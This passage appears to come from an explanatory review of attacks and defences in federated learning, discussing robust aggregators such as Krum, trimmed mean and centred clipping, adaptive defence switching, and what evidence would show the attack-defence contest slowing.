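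Kim and colleagues also consider servers that change their aggregator automatically when warning signs reach a critical level. In the two-by-two game, such switching can reduce accuracy. If the server always adopts the best reply to the last attack it saw, an attacker who knows this rule can always use the other attack. Accuracy then alternates between 40 and 50, averaging 45, whereas the server would get 50 by staying with defence 2. Centred clipping has a similar weakness because attackers can predict its reference point, which adapts in every round.

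Adapting works better if the server continues to choose at random but gradually raises the probability of whichever defence would have done better so far. This secures an average close to 60 in the long run, whatever the attacker does. However, the server has to estimate how each defence would have performed in every earlier run, which is difficult when nobody knows how accurate the model would have been without an attack.

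### What a slowing contest would look like

The clearest sign that the contest is ending would be a narrowing gap between a defence's proven guarantee and what the best known attack achieves against it under the same conditions. This gap is still wide for most aggregators. For example, the bounds on Krum's robustness coefficient are loose. Even an exact coefficient would only limit how far the aggregate can be from the honest participants' average in one round, and nobody has comparable upper and lower bounds on the success of backdoors.

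Another sign would be that each new attack on an established defence adds less harm than the one before, given equal numbers of attackers with equal knowledge. The opposite happened with centred clipping up to 2022. With five attackers among 25 participants, the two attacks of 2019 left accuracy at about 85 per cent, and the attack of 2022 left it at 49. In the Fashion-MNIST test with the most varied data, the trimmed mean's accuracy fell only from 59 to 51 per cent when Khan and colleagues used the stronger of two attacks. These two cases, tested under different conditions, are not enough to establish a trend, but benchmarks that keep their settings fixed for years could show one.

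Failed attacks would also be informative if researchers published them. A defence that several independent teams have failed to break, despite knowing exactly how it works, deserves more trust than one that has only been tested against older attacks. At present, readers usually can't tell whether a defence with no known attack is strong or whether nobody has tried to break it.

Benchmark results would also have to be consistent across studies. When an attack has little effect in one study and ruins training in another, the results depend as much on the researchers' settings as on the defences. Operators could help by reporting how many updates their aggregators reject, how many of those turn out to come from honest participants, and whether they have ever confirmed an attack. A long period without new attacks would be weak evidence by itself that the contest had ended, because researchers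 may have moved on to newer defences.
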